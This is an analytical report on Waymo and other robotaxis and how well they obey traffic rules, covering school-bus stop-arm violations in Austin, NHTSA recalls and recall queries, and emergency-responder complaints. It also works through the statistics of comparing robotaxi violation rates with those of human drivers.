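The December recall changed nothing on the road because, according to the recall report, every car already had the remedy. People often count the November update and the recall as two separate fixes that both failed. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, does so in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, though his criticism is otherwise careful. Waymo may have made a second update later. In early December the district lent it seven buses for a four-hour test, and School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* says the test led Waymo to update its software a couple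 of weeks later.

The five violations in the first half of November are also weaker evidence against the update than the district thought, because Waymo was still rolling it out and some or all of those cars may not have had it yet. The district's reading was understandable, since Waymo had assured it in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. The update's first clear failure came on December 1, two weeks after the rollout ended.

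Waymo may not have corrected the whole problem. The recall report ties only 12 citations to the defect, all between September 25 and November 14. The district had recorded 19 by November 14, starting in the first week of classes, before the August release was widely in use. At least some of the other seven must have had another cause.

The footage also suggests that the official explanation is incomplete. KXAN, an Austin television station, obtained the videos and found that some cars stopped briefly and then drove on, as the recall report describes. Others didn't stop at all, or passed the first of the bus's two stop arms, halted abruptly alongside, and then passed the second. The explanation fits some of the videos, so Koopman's claim that it "simply does not match up with the videos" is too sweeping. But it doesn't account for a car that never slowed down, and a fix aimed at cars that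 restart too early wouldn't necessarily help with that. The report also mentions other improvements around school buses, but doesn't specify them.

Waymo stresses that none of these incidents caused a collision, but 26 passes without an injury provide almost no evidence about the risk per pass, because illegal passes by human drivers also very rarely kill anyone. Vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses in the United States from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA figures quoted by FOX 7 Austin. Human drivers probably passed stopped buses illegally hundreds of millions of times over a similar period, if the estimate of 42 million a year in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) is roughly right.

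### January 12: the car and the person advising it

The NTSB has published a detailed preliminary account of the January 12 violation, in which a remote agent wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. It happened just before 8 a.m. on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. The bus was heading west, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

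Three human-driven vehicles passed the school bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car stayed where it was and sent a question to remote assistance. While it waited for an answer, a fourth vehicle passed in the lane to its right. The agent in Michigan answered "No", the Waymo car drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind it followed. Five human drivers and the robotaxi broke the law at this stop.

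In the first part of this encounter, the software alone did better than the five human drivers, stopping when none of them had. The stop-arm camera correctly recorded a violation, though an engineer checking only the car's first response would have correctly recorded compliance. The law applies to what the vehicle does, so compliance should be measured for the whole system, including the software, the remote agent, the interface between them, and the company's rule for when the agent's answer can let a stopped car proceed.

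*NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), an article in the trade magazine *School Bus Fleet*, has a headline that overstates the findings, because the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. The agent's answer was plainly wrong, but the investigators could still find the design at fault, for example if the agent had a poor view of the bus or if the software should have been able to recognize flashing lights without asking. A car with better perception might also have ignored a wrong answer.

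The November update was meant to stop the software from deciding on its own to move a waiting car, so it could have worked perfectly and still not prevented the January 12 incident. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had already asked Waymo in December to explain the role of remote assistance and to supply video of any remote session involved in an incident. Without those answers, an outsider can't tell which of the seven violations after November 17 were software errors and which were human ones.

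### Did the violations become less frequent?

Counting violations per school week gives a rough test of whether the fix worked. The approximate week counts below leave out about three weeks for the Thanksgiving and winter vacations, one for spring break, and the whole summer, and assume the new school year began in mid-August 2026.

| Period | School weeks | Violations | Per school week |
|---|---|---|---|
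| Before the update (August 19 to November 4, 2025) | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |
| During the rollout (November 5 to 17) | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| After the update (November 18 to February 10, 2026) | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| February 11 to March 31 | 6 | At least 1 | At least 0.2 |
| April 1 to November 9 | 20 | 0, if Waymo's statement is correct | 0 |

The weekly rate roughly halved in the three months after the update. This is weak evidence of improvement, since a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time even if the true rate hadn't changed. The drop may also understate the improvement, since Waymo's Austin fleet was probably driving more by the winter.

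The result still doesn't support Waymo's claim, made when it announced the recall in December, that the November software had improved performance beyond that of human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo used this claim to justify staying on the road during school hours. The cameras recorded three more violations in the two weeks after the announcement.

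### "No citations since March"

Waymo's later claim is much stronger evidence, if it is true. In November 2026, the company said that it had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The statement covers about seven months, but buses weren't running their normal routes for roughly a third of that time, which leaves about 20 school weeks. At the winter rate of 0.7 violations a week, the cameras should have caught about 13 more, and the chance of catching none would be around two in a million. Even if the true rate had been only a third of that, the chance would be about 1 percent.

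Chance is therefore a poor explanation. The cars may have learned to stop properly, or they may have met fewer buses, for instance if Waymo routed them away from bus stops at busy times without announcing it. Koopman had suggested this kind of rerouting and pointed out that districts publish their stops and schedules. It would be a sensible precaution, but it would make the cars safer around buses without making them any better at obeying the rule. There is no public evidence that Waymo rerouted its cars in this way.

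Camera coverage is the other uncertainty. The claim is about citations, and a citation for passing a bus usually requires a camera or a police officer. Waymo started driverless service in several new cities in 2026, and a clean record in a city without stop-arm cameras would be weak evidence of compliance. In Austin, the district could easily check the claim by confirming that its cameras ran as before and that it has mailed Waymo no citations since March 25. Until it does, the only support for the figure is the company's own statement, though the district could quickly contradict that statement if it were false.

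### The recall query and the counts that don't match

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the November 2025 software had fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing that software.

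The Austin record has 19 violations from before the remedy and only seven known ones from after it. If NHTSA's list includes all 19 and more than half of its incidents came after the remedy, it must include at least 20 later incidents, at least 13 of which are not among the dated Austin cases.

Waymo is the most likely source for them. In its December 2025 request, NHTSA required the company to report every alleged incident it knew of, even those without a citation. NHTSA also defined the behavior more broadly than Texas law does, to include passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm. Other cities are another possible source. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, the Los Angeles district had none on file, and several other districts didn't respond.

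Austin dominates the public record because its school buses have cameras, as Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on someone witnessing a violation. Austin had between 100 and 200 of Waymo's roughly 2,500 cars in late 2025, or 4 to 8 percent. By a crude extrapolation, if cars elsewhere had passed buses illegally at the same rate, the 19 Austin violations would correspond to between about 240 and 475 nationally. The real number was probably lower, because state laws differ on whether oncoming traffic must stop on wide roads, and some of Waymo's cities may have fewer school buses on its routes, but it could easily have been in the dozens.

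The published totals differ mainly because they count different things at different times:

- **19** is Austin ISD's count up to November 14, 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) still gave it a year later, next to a similarly old figure of six for Atlanta.
- **12** is the number of citations that Waymo attributed to the recalled defect.
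- **23, 24 and 25** all appeared in early 2026, as new cases came in and outlets used slightly older or newer figures.
- **8** is the number of Austin citations in the summary of the recall query. These may be the citations issued after the remedy, since that is what the query is about. The dated public cases come to seven, which is close but not equal.

This list omits the most important number, the total incidents, because NHTSA's summary marks both that total and the number reported by the manufacturer as confidential. Readers therefore know that most of the incidents came after the fix, but not whether that was 30 out of 50 or 300 out of 500.

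The update could have made a difference even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the remedy was complete, while the period afterward could be as long as a year. A fleet could cut its violation rate by two thirds and still have most of its incidents in the longer period. The cars may have improved a great deal and still had the defect after the recall, in which case Waymo and NHTSA would both be right.

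### Comparison with Austin's human drivers

Human drivers commit nearly all the stop-arm violations in Austin. By February 10, 2026, the cameras had caught about 8,000 of them that school year, along with 25 by Waymo cars. (The transport director's remark in January that the yearly total had fallen from over 10,000 to about 7,000 seems to compare full years with half of one.)

The School Transportation News column divides these numbers by the number of vehicles in the area. It finds that one in 263 of the 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin illegally passed a bus, compared with one in four of about 100 Waymo cars, a rate 65 times as high. Koopman assumes 200 Waymo cars and counts only the relevant part of Austin, and finds that 12 percent of Waymo's cars illegally passed a bus, compared with about 1 percent of other vehicles.

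Neither calculation allows for the distance each car drives. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo's fleet had about 2,000 vehicles and drove two million miles a week, or about 1,000 miles per car. A private car that covers 12,000 miles a year, roughly the American average, drives about 230 miles a week. Adjusting for mileage narrows the gap considerably. Koopman's 1 percent figure implies about 700,000 human-driven cars.

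| Waymo's violations per mile, compared with human drivers | 2.1 million human-driven vehicles | 700,000 human-driven vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Waymo cars in Austin | 15 times as many | 5 times as many |
| 200 Waymo cars in Austin | 8 times as many | 2.5 times as many |

Waymo does worse in every combination, which is hard to reconcile with its claim to be better than human drivers. But its cars probably meet more stopped buses per mile, because commuters do much of their driving on freeways. If a robotaxi met stopped buses three times as often per mile as the average local car, the lowest estimate in the table would slightly favor Waymo.

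Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires a count of their encounters with school buses, and Waymo has given only a rough figure. Blad quotes its chief safety officer telling KXAN in January that the cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly" nationwide. If that meant 3,000, and Austin's cars had their proportional share, they would have had between 120 and 240 encounters a week. At 1.5 violations a week, they would have broken the rule in about 1 percent of them. The 8,000 human violations would match that rate if human drivers had 800,000 encounters in the same period, or 14 vehicles per bus per school day.

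Fourteen vehicles per bus per day seems low for a city bus that makes many stops on busy streets, so human drivers probably broke the rule in fewer than 1 percent of encounters. But if "thousands" meant 9,000, Waymo's rate would be nearer 0.3 percent, and the break-even point would rise to almost 50 vehicles per bus per day. The actual number could be higher or lower than that. Waymo may also have counted buses that were not stopped, in which case its real violation rate was higher. At most, these figures support the conclusion that Waymo's compliance in late 2025 was high in absolute terms, at around 99 percent, but quite possibly still worse than that of the drivers around it.

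Waymo could replace this guesswork by publishing how often its vehicles improperly pass stopped school buses and how often human drivers do, but it doesn't appear to have published either rate. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the count needed to calculate the first rate. The recall report says that Waymo's safety board looked at "rates of human drivers improperly passing school buses" before deciding on the recall, so the company had a human benchmark when it claimed to outperform human drivers.

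Austin's police prefer to compare repeat violations. Pickford said that about 98 percent of people who got a citation in the first semester didn't get a second one, while Waymo got 24. This comparison is a bit unfair because 150 Waymo cars drive as much as several hundred people, who would also collect more than one citation between them. A fairer criticism is that Waymo's violations continued for at least seven months, even though it could have used the first citation to correct every car it runs. A citation to a human driver teaches only that driver to stop for buses.

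### Counting at crosswalks

An observer at a crosswalk can easily count the cars that stop, which the bus cameras leave out, as well as those that don't. In 2024, a Washington Post columnist in San Francisco did this on a small scale by repeatedly testing whether Waymo cars would stop for him at a marked crosswalk, and found that they often drove past. The software has changed many times since, so the result is now mostly of historical interest, but the method is still good.

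The difficulty is deciding what counts as an opportunity to yield. California requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian crossing within a marked crosswalk. A person looking at a phone on the curb isn't crossing, and a car that is ten feet away when someone steps out doesn't have a fair chance to stop. An observer has to set the criteria in advance, for example by counting only cars at least 150 feet away when the pedestrian's foot touched the road, and apply them to human drivers as well.

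If 6 of 20 robotaxis failed to stop, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. To reliably distinguish a fleet that fails 10 percent of the time from human drivers who fail 20 percent of the time, an observer needs about 200 approaches by each. In central San Francisco, a fixed video camera could record that many within weeks. Covering several crosswalks would keep one awkward location from determining the result.

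Speeding would be even easier to measure. Every car that passes a radar unit on an open road has one opportunity to speed, and the limit is posted. Cities already use radar units to decide where to put speed bumps, so they would only need to record which passing cars were robotaxis.

### Checking the rules in the car's own logs

A robotaxi records its position, its speed and what its sensors detect, so a program can check the recording against a traffic rule. Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold until something else happens. A simplified version of the Texas rule would be:

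*if a school bus ahead is stopped, its signals are active and the road is undivided, the car must stop before reaching the bus and remain stopped until the signals are off*

The program finds every stretch of driving where the first part of the rule is true and checks whether the second part is also true. This gives a compliance rate, which the cameras can't provide.

Waymo evidently does something like this already. According to its recall report, "field monitoring" detected a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus on September 22 and then drove on, and no citation followed. In October, its engineers were analyzing an increase in the rate at which its cars passed extended stop arms. The company thus had evidence of the problem from its own data, independently of the district's letter of October 29, but did not act quickly enough to prevent a dozen or more violations.

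The number of violations found depends on how the programmer specifies the rule. The rule needs some allowance for cases where a bus might switch on its lights when the car is too close to stop. NHTSA's definition, which includes a stop arm that is only beginning to move, would yield more violations from the same logs than the Texas version.

A more serious weakness is that the log records the software's interpretation of the scene. If the software fails to recognize the flashing lights, the condition "signals are active" is false in the log, and the program counts neither an encounter nor a violation. The worst perception errors would therefore be missing from the count, which would inflate the compliance rate. On January 12, a check that accepted the remote agent's "No" about the bus would have marked the car compliant.

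Austin's footage could help solve this problem. Each stop-arm video gives the time, the place and the true state of the signals, independently of Waymo. An investigator with access to the logs could check how many of the 26 recorded violations the program also finds. If it finds all 26, its count of encounters is probably trustworthy too. If it misses eight, the company's internal compliance rate is too favorable, and the missed cases would show where. NHTSA has asked Waymo for most of the necessary material, including video from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after each potential violation, and an account of how the company monitors whether its cars obey school-bus signals.

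## Complaints from cities, emergency services and the public

Complaints are a poor way to count violations because, unlike school-bus camera records, they exist only when someone was annoyed or frightened enough to complain. But they are the main public evidence on whether robotaxis obey police officers' directions and keep out of the way in an emergency. A car that blocks an ambulance usually hits nothing, so it produces no crash report.

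### Who complains, and who checks

Firefighters write some of the most detailed complaints. In San Francisco they first used a general form addressed to the head of the department. One such form, the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2022), describes Engine 12 on its way to a call at about 4 a.m. on April 5, 2022. A garbage truck had stopped in its lane. The engine would normally have gone around, but a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat came the other way and stopped right beside the truck. The engine had to wait for the garbage truck's driver.

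| Record | Who files it | What prompts it | Does anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire department report | Firefighters | A car gets in a crew's way | No routine outside check |
| Police report or email | Officers | A car ignores directions, enters a closure or crashes | Only if it leads to a crash investigation or a court case |
| 311 request (the city's non-emergency line) | Mostly residents | A near miss, a blocked street, noise | No |
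| City list or dashboard | Transport staff, who compile the other records | An entry arrives from another department or 311 | Not in Austin |
| Complaint to NHTSA | Anyone | A suspected safety defect | NHTSA looks for patterns but doesn't confirm each complaint |

NHTSA built its complaint form mainly for people reporting a fault in their own car. Pedestrians can use it to report a robotaxi, but few would think to, and they are unlikely to have the vehicle's identification number.

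Austin's list is the easiest to consult. Transport staff update it every Monday but don't validate the reports, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page. They also leave out incidents that appear only on social media. In *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, Bray (2025) told a city commission that Austin police who want to penalize a moving violation have to register a complaint with the court instead of writing a ticket. That is presumably much more work than emailing the transport department.

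### San Francisco in 2022 and 2023

By August 2023, San Francisco had received almost 600 reports of incidents involving driverless cars, according to *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by city officials to the California Public Utilities Commission. The officials thought this was probably a fraction of the true number. In an earlier set of calls, from 2022, 60 percent of the incidents were on the city's bike network, according to Newser's *This City's Self-Driving Cars Are Causing Oodles of 911 Calls*. That may only reflect which streets the cars used most.

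The fire department's file was smaller and more detailed, with 55 reports by August 8, 2023. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, published them and described 15. In 12 of the 15 cases, the robotaxi didn't hit or run over anything, so crash data would probably have missed most of them. On June 7, for example, a car blocked Engine 2 inside its station, and it took more than eight minutes to get the car into manual mode and move it.

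Nicholson and colleagues sorted the fire department's cases into five groups: blocking the way to an emergency, blocking a fire station, driving into an active scene, touching or nearly touching crews or equipment, and driving unpredictably nearby. Many of these cases involve specific laws. California drivers must yield to an emergency vehicle with its lights and sirens on, and a human who doesn't faces a $490 fine. Drivers are also prohibited from stopping within 15 feet of a fire station's driveway and from driving over a fire hose. Unpredictable driving near a fire is alarming but doesn't necessarily break a law.

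Crews wrote the vast majority of the 55 reports after the start of May 2023. The companies were expanding at the time, which would have caused more interference. But Mission Local had published the first dozen or so reports on May 1, so crews knew people were reading them. In June, the department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Some of the increase may therefore have come from crews reporting a larger share of incidents.

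Two members of Congress soon cited the reports in a letter to NHTSA, according to *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data* (2023), from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office. The state commission had already approved a citywide expansion on August 10. The City and County of San Francisco complained in a motion that the commission did so despite acknowledging the interference. Neither side in the political argument could cite a rate of unexpected stops, because Cruise and Waymo didn't disclose one.

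The city worried that incidents would increase as the fleets grew. Cruise's chief executive had said San Francisco had room for several thousand of its cars, perhaps ten times as many as it then had. If both companies had grown tenfold, the fire department could have expected about 550 reports over a similar period. The warning was reasonable, but it assumed that the cars' driving would not improve.

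### Austin's list

The Austin list had 248 entries by about the end of April 2026, according to The Austin Chronicle. They include collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that did not follow police directions. Axios reported earlier totals in *Complaints mount as robotaxis roll through Austin streets* (2023) and *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). The Dallas Observer (2026) counted 31 entries for 2026 by about mid-May, which implies a total of roughly 217 at the end of 2025.

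| Date | Total entries | New entries per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Early September 2023 | 19 | About 10 (since July) |
| December 10, 2024 | 73 | About 4 |
| End of 2025 (estimate) | 217 | About 11 |
| Spring 2026 | 248 | About 7 |

The number of entries rose and fell partly with the companies' operations. Of the first 73 entries, 53 were about Cruise, which paused its cars at the end of 2023 and then closed. Another 19 were about Waymo, which expanded in Austin in 2025 by offering rides through Uber.

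The drop in 2026 is more interesting because Waymo's fleet was still growing. It had just over 100 cars in Austin in August 2025, according to Bray, and 200 by early 2026, according to Government Technology. If most of the entries were about Waymo, the number per car fell by around two thirds. That could be due to better driving, or residents who reported strange robotaxis in 2023 may have stopped noticing them by 2026. The list isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

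The list also doesn't include mileage. Waymo's cars had driven 6.34 million miles in Austin through September 2025, according to Fortune (2026). If every entry through the end of 2025 were about Waymo, except those about Cruise and the one other early case, the rate would be at most about 26 entries per million miles, but there is no comparable figure for human drivers.

Crash counts give a rough idea of how much the city's list misses. The city recorded two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024, while federal data show just under two dozen in Austin, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The list therefore included about a tenth of them, although many of the federal cases were probably minor.

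The categories are also loose. Nearly 30 percent of the first 73 entries were "near misses", but these may not all be narrowly avoided crashes. City staff had used the same label for two occasions in September 2023 when cars hindered fire engines, according to Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023).

### The first 19 entries, one by one

FOX 7 Austin's *City of Austin releases new data on self-driving cars* covered the city's first release, which is short enough to read in full. The release mostly concerns Cruise cars from the summer of 2023, so it doesn't show how robotaxis drive now, but it does show what a complaint list contains.

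| What the entry describes | Residents | Police | Fire department | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance or general worry | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Driving that would probably break a traffic rule | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| A crash | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Too unclear to classify | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **8** | **4** | **7** | **19** |

Classifying the entries takes some judgment. For instance, one resident said that a car nearly hit him as he crossed the street, but the entry doesn't specify whether he had the right of way. Still, half of the residents' entries were about matters such as noise or the number of cars on their street, and none of the police or fire entries were. Anyone using such a list to study compliance should first separate the residents' entries from the police and fire entries.

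The city didn't record any of the 19 entries as confirmed, and its list had no column for outcomes. Four of the firefighters' entries mention photos or videos, and the two crashes left physical damage. The only evidence for the other 13 is the account of the person who reported each one, though a police officer describing a car that drove against his hand signals is a good witness.

An entry also doesn't correspond to one violation. One officer emailed that cars disobeyed police directing traffic almost nightly around events at the Moody Center, an arena near the University of Texas. That email might represent dozens of violations. Repeat complainants, by contrast, can be overrepresented. At least five of the seven fire department entries involved the same fire engine, Engine 2, whose crew may have met more robotaxis than other crews or may have been more conscientious about reporting them.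 Similarly, one station on Powell Street accounts for three of the 15 cases that Mission Local described from San Francisco's file.

Some burdens on emergency services involve no violation. Robotaxi companies' systems call 911 when a passenger seems unresponsive, and many of these passengers turn out to be asleep. These calls led to nearly 100 welfare checks in Austin, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Sleeping Robotaxi Passengers Trigger Emergency Responses and Strain First Responders* (2026).

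### Blocked emergency scenes

The best-known Austin case happened on March 1, 2026, after a gunman killed three people in the nightlife district. About eight minutes after the first 911 call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which took another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. A bystander's video of the scene spread widely, but city officials said the blockage hadn't significantly affected the response.

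A longer blockage that night got less attention. The Austin Chronicle reports that four or five Waymo cars lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried to wave them on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote staff. The video showed only the shorter incident, and the details of this one came out in late April, in testimony to the city council's committees.

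Publicity distorts crash records in the same way. Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023) collected 52 crashes from news reports for *AVOID*, mostly to cover cars with Level 2 systems. They found that 43.8 percent had killed or incapacitated someone, and attributed this to journalists' preference for severe crashes.

Other cases follow the Austin pattern. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. Body-camera video released in June 2026 showed that a deputy constable in Dallas had to drive an empty Waymo car out of the way of crews responding to a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

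A power cut caused the largest group of stalled cars. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire left about 130,000 customers in San Francisco without electricity and put out many traffic signals. Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. California drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. Waymo said that its cars are designed to do this but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge of requests had caused delays. It also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Companies rarely publish a figure this close to a count of how often their cars had to follow a rule, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of cars that got stuck.

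The power cut also shows that an average rate can be misleading for emergencies, because robotaxis seem most likely to need help when the city's crews have the least time to give it. Remote staff who could clear one stalled car in a minute can't keep up when a hundred need help at once. The fire department's busiest day for robotaxi reports in early 2023 had four, and violent wind brought down a record number of trees that day.

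### NHTSA's warning

On July 8, 2026, the head of NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The letter, NHTSA (2026), mentions cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It calls this a "functional insufficiency" and says emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

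The letter contains no counts, dates or company names. It describes the problem as a recent trend but doesn't account for growth in the number of robotaxis. But NHTSA's main argument doesn't depend on a trend. Fires and crashes happen every day in a large city, and a car that drives there should be able to cope with them.

NHTSA said that it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions to first responder interference. The headline of The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* made the letter sound stricter than it was by giving the companies until then to fix the problem. NHTSA didn't open an investigation alongside the letter, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), and Waymo declined to comment.

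### California's new duties

Since July 1, 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to provide a two-way communication link and answer it within 30 seconds, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Emergency officials can also send a geofencing directive, an electronic order that marks off an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reports that emergency workers also get a priority phone line, staffed day and night.

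A company could answer within the 30-second limit every time and still leave fire trucks waiting. In May 2023, a San Francisco firefighter spoke to a Waymo attendant through the window of a car that was blocking a fire truck. The attendant couldn't move the car and said that the firefighter couldn't either, and then the window rolled up mid-conversation. The quality of the help may also differ between companies, whose standards for remote staff "vary widely", according to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026).

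The geofencing rule is more promising as a test. Every directive has a time and a boundary, and the company knows where its cars are, so the DMV could calculate the share of directives for which all the cars left the area within two minutes. This would be a true compliance rate because it would count every occasion on which the company had to comply. The DMV would need to decide whether a company complies by sending the instruction within two minutes or only if the cars have left by then.

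Austin's dispatch system automatically emails robotaxi companies about emergencies, and the city expects them to voluntarily keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour. An emergency medical commander told the city council's committees that the zone around the March 1 shooting was "significantly smaller" than that. Austin couldn't enforce its expectation because Texas cities can't regulate robotaxis. The state has since required companies to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

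The DMV could also match California's new reports of stalled cars with fire and police complaints to see what share of the stalled cars each record misses. Such a comparison would have helped San Francisco in 2023, when the city had the complaints and the companies had the other records. The Frisc reported that many close calls in the city went unrecorded even after Cruise closed. Companies were still reluctant to share data, citing trade secrets and riders' privacy.

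### The companies' replies

Waymo told Axios in 2024 that rides with reported problems were a small fraction of the thousands it gave in Austin each week. That is surely true, but it doesn't show how often the cars obey police officers directing traffic, because on most rides they never encounter one. On October 19, 2024, with a Formula 1 race and a major football game in town, police reported two Waymo cars that ignored officers' directions. Suppose Waymo gave 5,000 rides that week and the cars encountered an officer directing traffic on 50. The two failures would be 0.04 percent of the rides but 4 percent of the encounters. Both percentages would be higher if police didn't report every failure.

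Waymo also said that its cars can stop when officers use appropriate hand signals, but on March 1, 2026, the officers at Sixth and Guadalupe wanted the cars to go. Stopping is easier because a car can stop even if it can't interpret the gesture. An Austin police lieutenant told the council's committees that officers had noticed the problem since July 2023, and that the cars were still following traffic signals more than the officers overriding those signals.

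The company also points to its training of emergency workers. By mid-2023 it had trained 2,500, more than 900 of them in San Francisco. The city's officials replied that the training didn't address the current problems, and that an officer directing traffic can't safely leave the intersection to talk to remote staff about one car. Training probably helped on Nueces Street, where the officer knew how to take over the car, but it only shortens a blockage after the car has failed to get out of the way.

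Some company replies concern a single event and are easier to check. After a shooting in San Francisco in June 2023, Cruise insisted that its car had behaved properly, but SFist (2023) published a video in which someone shouts that the car is blocking emergency crews and the car doesn't appear to move. In 2026, a video from Dallas appeared to show a Waymo car running a red light. Waymo said the light was "heavily dimmed", according to the Dallas Observer. The city could check that claim by inspecting the signal.

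Waymo could resolve many of the disputed complaints itself. It told Axios that it was aware of every incident reported to Austin, and its cars record what happens around them, so it could state which entries were accurate. It gave officials a detailed account of the March 1 shooting, including planned changes to its emergency procedures, but the account was confidential. Nobody from Waymo attended the committees' public meeting on the subject in April.

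## Defect investigations, recalls and permit orders

Austin's council committees got no public account from Waymo, because a Texas city cannot compel one. NHTSA and California's DMV can demand a company's data and have ways to get its cars off the road. They can also use investigations and orders to turn scattered reports into an official finding that something is wrong with how the cars drive.

### From scattered reports to a recall

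NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for similar events in complaints, crash reports and news stories. If its staff suspect a pattern, they open a preliminary evaluation and send the company an information request, a long list of questions with a deadline. The answers help them decide whether to close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, in which they gather more data and may test vehicles themselves. If they conclude there is a defect, NHTSA asks the company for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can eventually issue a formal order, which the company can fight in court, but companies nearly always file a recall before then.

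A company can file a recall at any stage, and must by law do so once it determines that its vehicles have a safety defect. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo called its November 2026 filings "voluntary recalls". "Voluntary" here means only that NHTSA had not ordered them.

NHTSA can open a recall query when incidents continue after a recall, as it did in Waymo's school bus case. A query may end with no further action, or NHTSA may press the company for a wider recall or a better remedy. The school bus case never reached an engineering analysis because Waymo filed its recall less than two months after the preliminary evaluation began.

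The legal test is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, so a traffic violation matters to NHTSA only as evidence of risk. Waymo's thousands of parking tickets in San Francisco are unlikely to lead to a recall, but a car that brakes too late for a pedestrian who steps out unlawfully might well lead to one, even if the car broke no rule.

The number of vehicles in a robotaxi recall is also easy to misread. When a carmaker recalls 4,000 cars for a bad part, only some of them may have it. Robotaxis share their software, so Waymo's filing for its June 2026 recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), puts the proportion of vehicles with the defect at 100 percent. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver, but the filing lists only 13 occasions on which a car malfunctioned.

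### What investigators can see

Regulators can request almost any information the company has. In the school-bus case, NHTSA asked for video and the number of stopped buses each car had encountered. California's DMV can also demand video and driving data. Investigators can use this material to check whether a complaint is accurate and, in principle, to calculate a compliance rate.

The public sees much less. NHTSA usually publishes its questions, but a company can ask it to keep the answers confidential. The recall filing is public but tends to be short. Waymo's June filing gives the dates of its internal meetings and describes 13 entries into construction zones, then refers to "these and other events" without giving the number of other events. The field for the cause of the defect is blank. The filing also omits how many closures the cars had handled correctly, which Waymo could have estimated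 from its own logs.

### How a California permit order differs

A federal recall can take months, while the DMV can restrict a permit within a day or two of an incident if it sees an imminent hazard. It can reduce the fleet, shrink its service area or limit the cars' speed, as Maxwell notes. These powers will soon matter for much heavier vehicles, because the rules that created them also allow driverless trucks and transit vehicles in the state, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

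The burden of proof also differs. In a contested federal case, NHTSA has to show that a defect exists, but once the DMV has restricted a permit, the company has to show that it has corrected the problem before the DMV will lift the restriction. That gives the company a strong reason to share data with the DMV, though not to publish them.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

The best-documented failure to obey temporary signs is Waymo's repeated entry into closed freeway lanes in 2026. The table combines Waymo's filings with news reports.

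| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the cases and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
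| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| June 16 to 29 | New software reaches every car capable of driverless operation |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| November 6 | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars enter coned-off lanes |
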